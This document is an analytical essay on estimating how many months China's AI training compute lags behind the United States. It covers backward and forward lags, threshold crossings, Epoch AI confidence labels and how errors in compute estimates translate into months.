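Comparing two models is the easiest method to explain because it requires no trend line, but it can produce startling results. DeepSeek released its V4 preview on 24 April 2026, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. V4-Pro's pre-training compute was 9.7e24 FLOP, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 37 months earlier, in March 2023.

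The lag for this pair is over three years, compared with the three to six months that DeepSeek gives for reasoning tests.

GPT-4 used more compute than V4-Pro, so comparing them slightly understates the lag. Developers release models of particular sizes at irregular intervals, so a follower's model nearly always falls between two of the leader's in compute. scaling01 describes three ways to handle this. The analyst can use the leader's next model up, which gives a shorter lag, or the next one down, which gives a longer lag. The analyst can also fit smooth trends to both sides' models.

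For test scores, it made little difference whether the lag was measured against individual models or fitted trends. scaling01 placed Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4-Pro, which gave a backward lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the fitted trends gave 6.1. American companies release models so often that those with neighbouring scores come out only weeks apart. The largest training runs are much rarer, so the choice of method can change a compute lag by many months.

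GPT-4 is the next model above V4-Pro in training compute, and counting from its release gives a lag of 37 months. If GPT-4 was on a trend of fivefold annual growth, American developers would have reached V4-Pro's level about six months earlier, in September 2022, which would make the lag 43 months. No known American model of that size came out then, so 37 months fits the record of releases better.

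Comparing V4-Pro with Grok 4 gives a second estimate. Grok 4 used about 5e26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or about 52 times as much as V4-Pro. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes 29 months to increase that much. Grok 4 is also nine months older than V4-Pro. The formula assumes that both compute figures are from the same date, so adding those nine months gives a total lag of 38 months.

These two estimates agree because American compute grew fairly steadily between GPT-4 and Grok 4, by a factor of almost four a year. The estimates rely on different American models, so a large error in the figure for GPT-4 wouldn't affect the estimate from Grok 4.

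Forward lags based on single models are much less reliable. V4-Pro used about three times as much pre-training compute as V3, which DeepSeek released 16 months earlier, so the company's compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would take nearly five years to reach Grok 4's compute. If its compute instead grew by a factor of 2.9 a year, the rate for the Chinese top ten, it would take under four. A growth rate based on two models is too uncertain for a five-year forecast, and one unusually large training run would make the forecast wrong.

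### One developer is not the Chinese frontier

DeepSeek is a popular choice for these comparisons because it publishes the numbers needed for the calculation, but it isn't necessarily the Chinese developer with the largest training runs. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 already had four Chinese models with more compute than V4-Pro, led by GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro. Kimi K3, released three months after V4-Pro, has over twice as many active parameters.

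A country's frontier is the largest run by any of its developers, so its lag can't be longer than that of any of its companies. If Doubao-pro or GLM-4-Plus used as much compute as the list shows, the American model to compare with the Chinese record is Gemini Ultra (5.0e25 FLOP), which Google announced in December 2023. In that case, China's backward lag in April 2026 was about 28 months, nine months shorter than DeepSeek's.

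Both of those Chinese records are uncertain, since Epoch AI inferred one from benchmark scores and the other may count inactive parameters. Without them, the largest Chinese run on the list is an early version of GLM-4, at 1.2e25 FLOP, and the first American model to exceed it is GPT-4. The national lag would then be 37 months, the same as for V4-Pro. The DeepSeek comparison is a fair measure of China's lag only if the two largest Chinese figures are wrong.

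A company may also train a smaller model than it could. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier, so comparing the two would make OpenAI appear to have fallen behind its own earlier model. DeepSeek may likewise have chosen V4-Pro's size partly to make it cheap to run. A single model is evidence of how much compute a developer used, which may be much less than it could have used.

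National trends fitted to a few models can go wrong too. On test scores, scaling01's trend for Moonshot alone reaches the level of Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, but the trend for China as a whole reaches it only in March 2027. These dates can't both be right, since China reaches that level as soon as Moonshot does. They conflict because the lines were fitted separately to different sets of models. This is a good reason to check that a projected national date is no later than the earliest date projected for a company in that country.

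A backward lag also depends on when it is measured. It shrinks when a record-setting Chinese model comes out, then grows by a month every month until a larger Chinese model is released. The lag on release day and the lag today are both legitimate, but a comparison over time should use only one of them.

### Lags that are still open

Threshold crossing avoids some of these problems. It needs no growth rate, and an error in a compute estimate matters only if it moves a model across the threshold. But it works only if both sides have crossed the threshold.

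No known Chinese model has passed 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's table *Compute-intensive models* dates the first American model to do so, Grok-3, to 17 February 2025. By 5 December 2026, the lag at this threshold was at least 21 months. Counting from Grok-3's version release in April 2025, it was at least 19 months. Both minimums will rise until a Chinese developer crosses the threshold.

Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't close the gap. Its Hugging Face page lists 104 billion active parameters, so to reach 1e26 FLOP, Moonshot would have had to pre-train it on 160 trillion tokens, about five times as many as DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

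ByteDance's reported model with up to 10 trillion parameters has a better chance of reaching 1e26 FLOP, but only if the leak is right and the model's active parameters and training tokens are near the top of their plausible ranges. If ByteDance released such a model in March 2027, the lag at 1e26 would close at about 25 months. The lag would stay open if the model used only 2e25 FLOP. It would also stay open in the databases if ByteDance trained a 1e26 model but kept it secret, even though a Chinese company would have completed a run of that size.

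No Chinese model is known to have been trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, which is some evidence about Chinese growth. If a Chinese developer had already used 2.5e25 FLOP by mid-2025, as the database entry for Doubao-pro indicates, growth of 2.9 times a year would have taken the largest Chinese training run past 1e26 by about October 2026. Either Chinese growth has been slower than that, or the Doubao-pro figure is too high, or such a model exists and nobody outside the company knows its size.

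Open lags need care when analysts compare different thresholds. An American model first reached 1e26 FLOP in February 2025 and 5e26, Grok 4's level, in July 2025. As of early December 2026, the minimum lags are therefore 21 months and nearly 17 months. The second lag is smaller only because less time has passed since an American model reached that threshold, but on a chart it would look as if China were catching up there.

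Dropping the open lags from the analysis is worse. The thresholds China has already crossed are partly the ones it reached quickly, so an average over them alone is too short. Statisticians call an open lag right-censored and have methods for including it, which medical researchers also use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. With so few thresholds, it is usually enough to report the open lag as a minimum, with the date it was calculated.

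Grok-3 also complicates any lag measured at 1e26, because it used 4.6 times that much compute. The excess equals 11 months of growth at a fivefold annual rate. A Chinese model that barely passed 1e26 in March 2027 would be 25 months behind Grok-3 by date, but about three years behind a smooth American trend through Grok-3.

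## How large the error on a months-behind figure is

A lag calculated from one Chinese and one American model can easily be wrong by a year. Even if both models have Epoch AI's best confidence label, the possible errors in their compute figures combine to about 12 months in either direction. A trend line through dozens of models is more precise because many of the errors cancel out. But adding models doesn't reduce an error that affects all of one country's records, such as a wrong assumption about how efficiently Chinese companies use their chips.

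### The confidence labels

Epoch AI labels its records Confident, Likely or Speculative. Nine times out of ten, the true value should be within a factor of 3 of the recorded value for Confident records, 10 for Likely records and 31 for Speculative records. Epoch AI gave the labels this meaning in June 2024, so some older records may still have labels from before the change.

The label depends on how much the staff had to guess. A record is Confident if the developer reported the values or everything needed to calculate them. It usually stays Confident if only the utilisation is missing, because the typical range of 30 to 50% is narrow. MedBERT's developers reported training the medical language model for a week on one V100 but didn't report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. A gap like that can lower a record to Likely. If staff have to guess both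 the hardware and the training time, the record is usually Speculative.

Each confidence label covers a whole record and reflects the most uncertain of its compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring any that are blank. According to Epoch AI, 3,535 records have an entry in the confidence field but only 1,429 have a compute figure, so counting the records labeled "Confident" would greatly overstate how many models have reliable compute estimates. The field can also hold other statuses, such as "Unverified", which is how GPT-5.2 is marked in the table Epoch AI uses to compare American and Chinese capabilities.

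The list of models above 1e25 FLOP has its own labels: High-precision, Low-precision and Speculative. GPT-4 is Low-precision on the list but Speculative in the documentation, although the two sets of labels look like the same scale under different names. If Low-precision means the same as Likely, the possible error in GPT-4's figure is a factor of 10 according to the list and 31 according to the documentation.

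### From error factors to months

The formula for the lag also converts an error into months when the error factor replaces the compute gap. The table uses growth rates from Epoch AI's January 2025 study. The backward lag uses the rate outside China, a factor of 4.8 a year, and the forward lag uses the rate in China, a factor of 2.9 a year.

| Error in one compute figure | Factor | Backward lag (months) | Forward lag (months) |
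|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of imputation from benchmark scores | 2.2 | 6 | 9 |
| Confident | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Likely | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| Speculative | 31 | 26 | 39 |

A comparison involves two compute figures, and both can be wrong. If the errors are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, they combine as the square root of the sum of squares. For the backward lag between two Confident records, this gives

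√(8.4² + 8.4²) = 11.9 months

If the calculated lag is 16 months, the 90% range is about 4 to 28 months. When one record is Confident and the other is Speculative, the combined error is 28 months. Perfect information about the Confident model would reduce that error only to 26 months, so better Chinese records would reduce it little when the American model is poorly documented.

Three labels are too few to describe accuracy well. The formula gives DeepSeek-V3's compute to within 10 or 20%, and Meta published similar details for Llama 3.1-405B. Even if both figures are 20% uncertain, the error on a comparison between them is two months, not 12. The notes on the individual records are therefore worth reading before quoting the labels.

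These conversions apply to a lag calculated from the compute gap. If the analyst instead looks for the first American model with at least as much compute, small errors often have no effect, while larger ones can make the lag jump. Doubling the estimate of V4-Pro's compute would leave it below GPT-4's, so the lag would stay at 37 months. Tripling it would make Gemini Ultra the first American model with at least as much, and the lag would drop to 28 months.

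Uncertainty about the growth rate, by contrast, causes a larger error in longer lags. At Epoch AI's range of four- to six-fold growth a year, an 8.4-fold gap is a lag of 14 to 18 months, and a 52-fold gap, like the one between V4-Pro and Grok 4, is a lag of 26 to 34 months.

### How accurate compute estimates are

Compute estimates can be very accurate when developers publish the details. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares the simple formula with a full calculation for Llama 3.1-405B. The formula gave 3.8e25 FLOP and the full calculation 4.06e25, a difference of about 6%, or less than half a month of lag. The study also reports that counting operations and counting chip-hours usually give similar answers and differ by at most a factor of two, even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.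 A factor of two is equivalent to about five months of lag.

Utilisation is a bigger problem if chip-hours are the only evidence. Epoch AI's database records it for only 63 of 3,731 models. Erben and colleagues give a range of 20 to 60% for language models, which is wider than Epoch AI's. They cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s. Over 95 days, those chips would perform 1.3e25 operations at 20% utilisation and 3.8e25 at 60%. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1e25 corresponds to 33%. An analyst who picks a value near the middle of the range can be wrong by a factor of 1.7, or about four months, even if the report about the chips is accurate.

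Developers should be able to estimate their own models' training compute more accurately. PPC Land reports that the EU's guidelines require companies' estimates to be accurate to within 30%, which corresponds to an error of about two months in the lag.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a closed model's parameter count from its answers to 1,400 questions about obscure facts, on the theory that a model needs parameters to store facts it can't work out. Li calibrated the test on 93 models of known size. In cross-validation, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% interval for a new model is about a factor of three either way.

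That accuracy is similar to a Confident record's, but it applies to parameters rather than compute. Compute depends on active parameters, whereas scores on Li's test track total parameters more closely. If the active share and the token count are each known only to within a factor of two, the combined error on compute is a factor of 4.4, or 11 months. The test also underestimates the size of models that refuse many questions.

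*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) describes another method, NightVision, which estimated parameter counts with an average error of about 65%. An estimate 65% too high would shift the lag by about four months, and one 65% too low would shift it by about eight. The tested models had between 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about models a hundred times larger.

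These methods can help to rule out extreme guesses, but they are not yet good enough to fill the gaps in the American record.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

If the errors in individual records are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of models. Averaging ten Likely records reduces the error from 18 months to under six. Analysts read the current lag off the end of a trend line, where the error is about twice that of the average because the slope is also uncertain. With lines through 49 Chinese and 60 other models, as in Epoch AI's January 2025 study, the error in the lag is about three months if all the records are Confident and seven if they are all Likely. The true error would be a little larger because the Chinese line bends, so fewer models determine its final slope.

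An error shared by many estimates, such as a wrong assumption about utilisation, doesn't shrink when the estimates are combined. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on H800s. This is below the database's usual range because the H800 has worse memory and interconnect bandwidth than the H100. In each round of their simulation, they drew one utilisation figure and applied it to all the models. This was the right choice, because separate draws would have let the errors cancel out and made the total look too precise.

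If Chinese companies typically achieve 25% utilisation and the database assumes 40%, its chip-hour estimates for Chinese models are 1.6 times too high. This makes the lag look almost four months shorter than it is, whether the analyst uses five such records or 50. It doesn't affect models like DeepSeek-V3, whose compute is estimated by counting operations. If American estimates were also 1.6 times too high, the ratio between the two countries' estimates, and therefore the lag, would be unaffected.

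*Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimated the emissions from training 5,227 AI models, also avoids treating all errors as independent. It puts the uncertainty in the total at about 40%, an average of the errors for three groups of models, weighted by their share of emissions. Independent errors would have cancelled out much more when summed over thousands of models.

Errors in imputed figures partly average out, but not if the method tends to overestimate the training compute of efficient models. It overestimated compute for all three Chinese models in Epoch AI's leave-one-out test, so averaging more imputed Chinese figures might reduce the random error without correcting the overestimate.

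Missing models also cause a shared error. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited a sample of 62 AI systems up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed system from 2026. Costa warns against treating such gaps as random. Most leading American models are closed, so a trend line through the remaining American records can look precise but be too low.

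Compute figures that leave out synthetic data generation and post-training can cause a similar error. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, Epoch AI reports that generating synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as pre-training. Leaving out that much on only one side of the comparison changes the lag by less than two months. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 6e23 FLOP, or 20% of V3's pre-training compute. Leaving that out would change the lag by one to two months.

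The error could become much larger. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% to 100% of pre-training compute in six to ten months, though Epoch AI didn't expect the growth to last much longer than a year. If American companies have reached that point and the estimates of their compute cover only pre-training, those estimates are half the true total. The estimated lag would then be about five months too short, assuming Chinese companies use little compute for post-training.

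### The largest estimate is probably too high

When analysts compare each country's largest training run, they pick the largest of several uncertain estimates, which is more likely than the others to be too high.

Suppose a country has five models, each trained with exactly 1e25 FLOP. If the estimates have errors typical of Confident records, the largest estimate will usually be about twice the true value, an overstatement of six months. With errors typical of Likely records, it will usually be about five times the true value, an overstatement of 12 months. If the United States had Likely records and China had Confident ones, China would therefore appear to be about six months behind even if both countries' training runs were the same size.

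American records are generally vaguer. On its list of models above 1e25 FLOP, Epoch AI gives a High-precision label to six of the 18 American models that have a compute figure, and to three of the four Chinese ones. This should tend to make China's lag look longer than it is. But the top model from each country is an exception. Grok-3 is High-precision and has three times as much compute as the next American model, so it probably isn't in first place by luck. GLM-4-Plus has the largest Chinese figure, 3.6e25 FLOP, and is the only Low-precision model of the four. Comparing these two models probably makes the lag look too short.

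A common correction moves an uncertain estimate towards the typical value for its group. The geometric mean of the other three Chinese figures is 1.5e25 FLOP. If the error on GLM-4-Plus is about as large as the normal variation between top Chinese models, the best guess is halfway between its estimate and that mean on a logarithmic scale, or 2.3e25 FLOP. This adds about three months to the lag.

Simulation can make the bias worse. If an analyst redraws every compute figure at random from its interval and takes the largest in each round, the result adds a new overestimate to the original one. Using the top ten models instead of the largest one reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, since some models are in the top ten only because their estimates are too high.

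### GLM-4 and the 1e25 threshold

An early version of Z.ai's GLM-4, from January 2024, shows how uncertain a threshold crossing can be. Epoch AI estimates its compute at 1.2e25 FLOP from the parameter count and dataset size, and labels the estimate "High-precision". If that label means the same as "Confident", the 90% interval runs from 4e24 to 3.6e25 FLOP, and the probability that GLM-4 passed the 1e25 threshold is only about 60%. The estimate would fall below the threshold if either the parameter count or the token count were 17% lower.

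GPT-4 passed 1e25 FLOP in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's estimate, so China's lag at this threshold is 10 months if GLM-4 counts. If it doesn't, the next candidates are GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro, but both figures are doubtful. The first well-documented Chinese model above the threshold is Huawei's Pangu Ultra, from April 2025, which gives a lag of 25 months. A 20% difference in one model's compute could change the estimated lag by more than a year.

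The 22 models that Epoch AI couldn't rule out could make China's crossing date earlier. Some have estimates just below the 1e25 FLOP threshold, with intervals that include it. Others have no estimate, but Epoch AI suspects they may be above the threshold because of their leaderboard rankings and their developers' resources. The crossing date depends on the earliest model above the threshold, so even a few unlikely candidates matter. If three of the 22 were Chinese models older than GLM-4, each with an independent 15% chance of being above the threshold, there would be a nearly 40% chance that at least one of them was.

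Reporting the lag both with and without the borderline models is sensible, because giving only the 10-month figure would make the lag seem far more certain than the records justify.

### What a regression interval covers

Epoch AI calculated the shaded 90% interval around each trend line in its January 2025 study by bootstrapping, which resamples the models but keeps their compute figures as recorded.

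Independent errors in the records still widen the interval, because they scatter the models around the line, but shared errors don't. If every Chinese figure were 1.6 times too high, all the Chinese points would move up together, so the shaded band would be just as narrow. The estimated lag, however, would be almost four months too short.

The interval also leaves out uncertainty from some of the analyst's choices. If Epoch AI had required five models on each side of a bend instead of ten, the preferred line for models outside China would have bent in late 2019 and then grown by a factor of 4.4 a year instead of 4.8. For the same compute gap, the backward lag would be 17 months instead of 16.

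The 16-month estimate could be off by roughly seven months either way, which gives a range of 9 to 23 months. The rounding of Epoch AI's two-year figure and the choice of trend line contribute about two months of error. Independent errors contribute about five if the records are a mix of Confident and Likely, and a plausible allowance for shared errors is four. The seven-month total treats these three amounts as independent of each other.

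### What to report with a lag

A months-behind figure should come with its definition, such as backward lag or threshold crossing. It also needs a description of the models in each group, the date of the database snapshot, the share of compute figures that come from benchmark scores, and a range that allows for errors in the records.

The snapshot date matters even for well-known models, because Epoch AI revises its estimates. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cited Epoch AI as listing two public models above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI's later list also has two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic didn't release Opus 4 until May, so at least one of the April models must have had its estimate lowered below the threshold or been removed from the list.

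In Epoch AI's data of 7 January 2025, the training-compute trend for the largest Chinese language and multimodal models was about 16 months behind the trend for the rest of the world, with a plausible range of 9 to 23 months. This lag is measured back to the date when the rest of the world's trend was at the Chinese trend's latest level. At most 11 of the 109 compute figures came from benchmark scores.

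## How the figure moved from 2022 to 2026

China's compute lag was about 16 months in late 2021 and had probably grown to between 24 and 33 months by December 2026. The increase looks uneven because a few doubtful records from 2024 make China seem to have nearly caught up for a while. Larger American training runs explain most of the long-term increase, but later corrections to the database also moved the figure by several months.

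### Matching GPT-3

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 26 large Chinese models released over the next two and a half years. By parameter count, China caught up in 11 months, with Huawei's 207-billion-parameter PanGu-α in April 2021. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, had 245 billion parameters that October.

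Catching up in compute took longer. Huawei's team stopped training PanGu-α after only 40 billion tokens, so the model used about a fifth as much compute as GPT-3. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-3's training compute. Inspur reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan 1.0 and 3,650 for GPT-3. A petaFLOP/s-day is 1e15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64e19 FLOP, so the totals are 3.5e23 and 3.2e23 FLOP. Yuan 1.0 came out 16 months after GPT-3, so that was China's lag at this level of compute.

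Some of the compute figures in the study need correcting before anyone fits a trend to them.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Compute as tabulated (FLOP) | Compute recalculated (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | 5.8e22 | 5.0e22 to 6.9e22 |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4.1e23 | 3.5e23 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | 4.2e22 | 3.1e23 |
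| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | 4.6e22 | possibly 3.7e23 |

Ding and Xiao's table gives 4.2e22 FLOP for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but their text gives 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.1e23 FLOP. The higher figure is almost certainly right. Baidu's researchers estimated that the run would take 28 days on 2,048 V100s, which implies a utilisation of 51% for the higher figure and 7% for the lower one.

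The entry for GLM-130B, an early model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu, also looks too low. It is based on 96 A100 chips running for two months, enough to train the model on only about 59 billion tokens. If the 96 were standard eight-chip servers, training took about 3.7e23 FLOP. The worst entry is for the original ERNIE 3.0. For its 10 billion parameters and 375 billion training tokens, the usual formula gives 2.3e22 FLOP, over nine thousand times the figure in the table.

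With the corrected figures, three Chinese models roughly matched GPT-3 in training compute between October 2021 and August 2022, and none far exceeded it. The uncorrected table instead shows Chinese training compute peaking with Yuan 1.0 and then falling almost tenfold.

### A slowdown that began before the chip controls

American developers were using more compute by then. Google trained PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from April 2022, on 780 billion tokens. That works out to 2.5e24 FLOP, seven times the training compute of Yuan 1.0.

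At the end of 2022, GPT-3 was still the largest American training run that a Chinese developer was known to have matched. It was 31 months old, which implies a lag of 31 months. Comparing compute with PaLM gives a shorter lag of about 24 months: a sevenfold gap takes 15 months to close at fivefold annual growth, and PaLM had been out for nine months. The first estimate is longer because GPT-3 was unusually large for its time. By either estimate, the lag had grown by at least eight months since Yuan 1.0.

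The slowdown predates the American export controls of October 2022, since Epoch AI's preferred trend line for China bends a year earlier. The alternative line's jump in April 2021 plausibly reflects the release that month of PanGu-α and Alibaba's PLUG, each of which used several times as much compute as any earlier Chinese model in Ding and Xiao's table.

Chinese developers were already short of compute in 2021. Alibaba had planned to train PLUG on 128 A100s for 120 days but stopped after 35. Ding and Xiao cite this and PanGu-α's short training run as evidence that limited compute held back the performance of some Chinese models.

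Some developers also pursued parameter counts instead of compute. Alibaba's M6-10T, a mixture-of-experts model from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters but took only 5.5e21 FLOP to train, less than 2% of GPT-3's compute. The size of ByteDance's reported 10-trillion-parameter model therefore does not by itself show that its training run was large.

It is harder to say whether the controls slowed Chinese growth further after October 2022. Epoch AI allowed each trend line to bend at most once, so its preferred fit can't show both a slowdown in 2021 and another a year later. Chinese developers could also keep using chips they already owned, and Nvidia sold them the H800 until October 2023. Any effect would therefore have appeared gradually, in models from 2024 onwards.

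### Crossing 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP

The dates when models crossed training-compute thresholds cover a longer period than Epoch AI's study, which ends in January 2025. The table starts at 3e23 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-3, and includes only language and multimodal models.

| Threshold (FLOP) | First American model | First Chinese model | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3e23 | GPT-3, May 2020 | Yuan 1.0, October 2021 | 16 |
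| 1e24 | PaLM, April 2022 | Qwen-72B, November 2023 | about 20 |
| 1e25, all records | GPT-4, March 2023 | GLM-4, January 2024 | 10 |
| 1e25, without GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus | GPT-4, March 2023 | Doubao-pro, October 2024 | 19 |
| 1e25, best-documented Chinese model | GPT-4, March 2023 | Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 25 |
| 1e26 | Grok-3, February 2025 | none known by 5 December 2026 | at least 21 |

The 1e24 row comes from the compute formula rather than database records. Alibaba trained Qwen-72B on 3 trillion tokens, which took 1.3e24 FLOP. Another Chinese company may have crossed 1e24 FLOP a few months earlier, which would shorten the lag. The American model Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia released in October 2021, was just below the threshold at 8.6e23 FLOP. Counting it would lengthen the lag to about 26 months.

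If every record is right, China's lag halved between 1e24 and 1e25 and then at least doubled by 1e26. That pattern is possible but strange, and it depends on GLM-4, which is barely above the 1e25 threshold. If Pangu Ultra was instead the first Chinese model above 1e25, the lag grows from 16 to 20 to 25 months, and the lag at 1e26 will exceed 25 months in April 2027 if no Chinese model has crossed that threshold by then. This steadier growth is more believable, although it may overstate the lag at 1e25 by excluding Chinese runs that did cross the threshold.

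The date when an American model first passed 1e26 FLOP has become less certain. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI estimated Grok-3's training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP and labeled the estimate High-precision. By December 2025, it had lowered the estimate to 3.5e26 FLOP in its capability table and labeled it Likely. If errors are log-normal, the probability that Grok-3 passed 1e26 FLOP falls from about 99% to about 80%. If it didn't, the first American model to do so was probably Grok 4 in July 2025, and the minimum lag would be nearly 17 months.

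### From one model to six

A crossing date depends on one model from each country. To include later models, this comparison pairs the second Chinese model above 1e25 FLOP with the second American one, and so on. The compute figures come from Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K3 added. The comparison omits models without a compute figure.

| Place in order above 1e25 | American model | Chinese model | Lag (months) |
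|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GLM-4, January 2024 | 10 |
| 2 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | GLM-4-Plus, August 2024 | 10 |
| 3 | Inflection-2, November 2023 | Doubao-pro, October 2024 | 11 |
| 4 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | Pangu Ultra, April 2025 | 16 |
| 5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Qwen3-Max, September 2025 | 19 |
| 6 | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 28 |

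The lag nearly triples across the rows, even though every row uses the same amount of training compute, 1e25 FLOP. American companies went from one model of this size to six within a year, while Chinese companies took two and a half years. Training one such model seems to have been much easier for China than training them routinely, as one would expect if chips were scarce.

The early Chinese entries are the least reliable. Excluding GLM-4, GLM-4-Plus and Doubao-pro leaves three rows, with lags of 25, 22 and 32 months, and makes the increase smaller and less regular. Qwen3-Max is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5e25 FLOP but labels the estimate "Speculative", so the model is only slightly more likely than not to have passed the threshold.

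Adding missing Chinese models could shorten the later lags but not lengthen them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls just under the threshold when only pre-training is counted. If included, it would be the sixth Chinese model, with a lag of 26 months. Alibaba or Z.ai may have trained a model of this size without publishing enough for an estimate. But for the sixth lag to be no more than 19 months, a sixth Chinese model would have had to appear by October 2025.

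### Published statements since January 2025

In January 2025, Epoch AI found that China needed about two years to reach the leaders' level of training compute. This is still the best-known estimate of the compute lag as a length of time. Later statements mostly describe whether the gap grew or shrank. In April 2026, Epoch AI concluded that the gap in training compute had grown, "though not dramatically so". It guessed that the gap in companies' total compute had barely changed, but said there was too little data to be sure.

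In April 2026, the largest training-compute figures on record were 5e26 FLOP for a US model, Grok 4, and 3.6e25 FLOP for a Chinese one, GLM-4-Plus, a ratio of 14. This agrees fairly well with the January 2025 trend lines, which imply that the gap had grown from 8.4-fold to about 16-fold by then. The agreement is weaker than it looks, though, because the figure for GLM-4-Plus is probably too high. Epoch AI also suspects that Grok 3, Grok 4 and Doubao-pro are inefficient for their size.

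The same essay compares two early reasoning models, estimating 4e24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and, speculatively, 4e25 for OpenAI's o1. At fivefold growth per year, a tenfold gap equals 17 months, close to the 16 months from the January 2025 trend lines. But the o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

Chinese executives have been no more optimistic. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai as suggesting that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that the company lacked "the luxury to simply scale up compute", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Neither gave a number of months, and both had reasons to stress the shortage, since saying that a company has few chips makes its models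 look more impressive.

### The Chinese models of 2026 against American runs

The training compute of well-documented Chinese flagship models hardly grew during 2025. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek-R1 at 4.0e24 FLOP in January, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B at 4.8e24 in April and Kimi K2 Thinking at 4.2e24 in November. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released for free in August, took 4.9e24. Meanwhile, the largest American training run on record grew about tenfold, from Gemini Ultra to Grok 4.

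Chinese training runs began to grow again in 2026. Moonshot's K2.5 used 5.8e24 FLOP and DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 9.7e24. Kimi K3 then used roughly 9.7e24 to 2.1e25, depending on its undisclosed token count. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot opened its report by criticising open-model developers for improving reinforcement learning and inference while keeping pre-training at about the same scale. The 2025 records support that criticism.

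Training compute is harder to estimate for Alibaba and Z.ai. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, according to NDTV. If 3 to 5.5% of them are active, as in DeepSeek's V4-Pro and V3, training it on 33 trillion tokens would take 1.4e25 to 2.6e25 FLOP, about the same as K3. The last GLM model with a compute figure is GLM-4.7, at 4.4e24 FLOP. Epoch AI gives none for GLM-5 or GLM-5.1. ByteDance may be training a much larger model, but it can't be included in the comparison until its size is known.

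Grok 4 used 24 to 52 times as much compute as K3 and came out a year earlier. At fivefold annual growth, that puts K3 about 36 to 41 months behind. Epoch AI speculatively puts GPT-5 at 6.6e25 FLOP. K3 used between a seventh and a third as much, so the same calculation puts it 20 to 26 months behind GPT-5. This comparison understates the national lag because GPT-5 was far from the largest American run, but it suggests that most of the gap between K3 and the American record is due to xAI.

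The figure for GPT-5 is another sign that the 6.4e25 FLOP listed for GPT-4.5 is too low, since GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5.

Only guesses are available for the sizes of the American flagship models of 2026. A commenter on *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* estimated from Anthropic's prices that Claude Opus 4.8 has 650 billion active parameters and Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 104 billion. If Anthropic had used as many training tokens as Moonshot, Mythos 5 would have taken 12.5 times as much compute as K3, equivalent to a lag of 19 months. The lag behind Opus 4.8 would be 14 months.

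The commenter assumes that about one in eight of Mythos 5's parameters is active, so the guess implies about 10 trillion in total, which matches a rumour that scaling01 reports for Mythos. The guess for Opus 4.8 implies around 3 trillion, but scaling01 cites a remark by the chief executive of Cursor, a coding company, that suggests about 1.5 trillion. The same commenter's early guess for K3 was far too low. These estimates are useful for checking that the gap is plausible, but they shouldn't be included in a trend.

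Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates a much shorter lag for K3, with the quality of its pre-training about eight months behind, according to the same post. His figure is a capability lag, because he was judging how capable the pre-trained model is, partly from what it can work out in a single pass without step-by-step reasoning.

### New runs, added records and revised estimates

A published lag can change because a company finished a larger run, because database staff added an older model, or because they revised an estimate. Only new runs change how far behind China actually is. Someone with an old copy of the database and a new one can separate these effects:

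1. Calculate the lag from the old copy.
2. Add the models that were already out at the time but appear only in the new copy. Any change comes from added records.
3. Replace the old compute figures with the new ones. Any further change comes from revisions.
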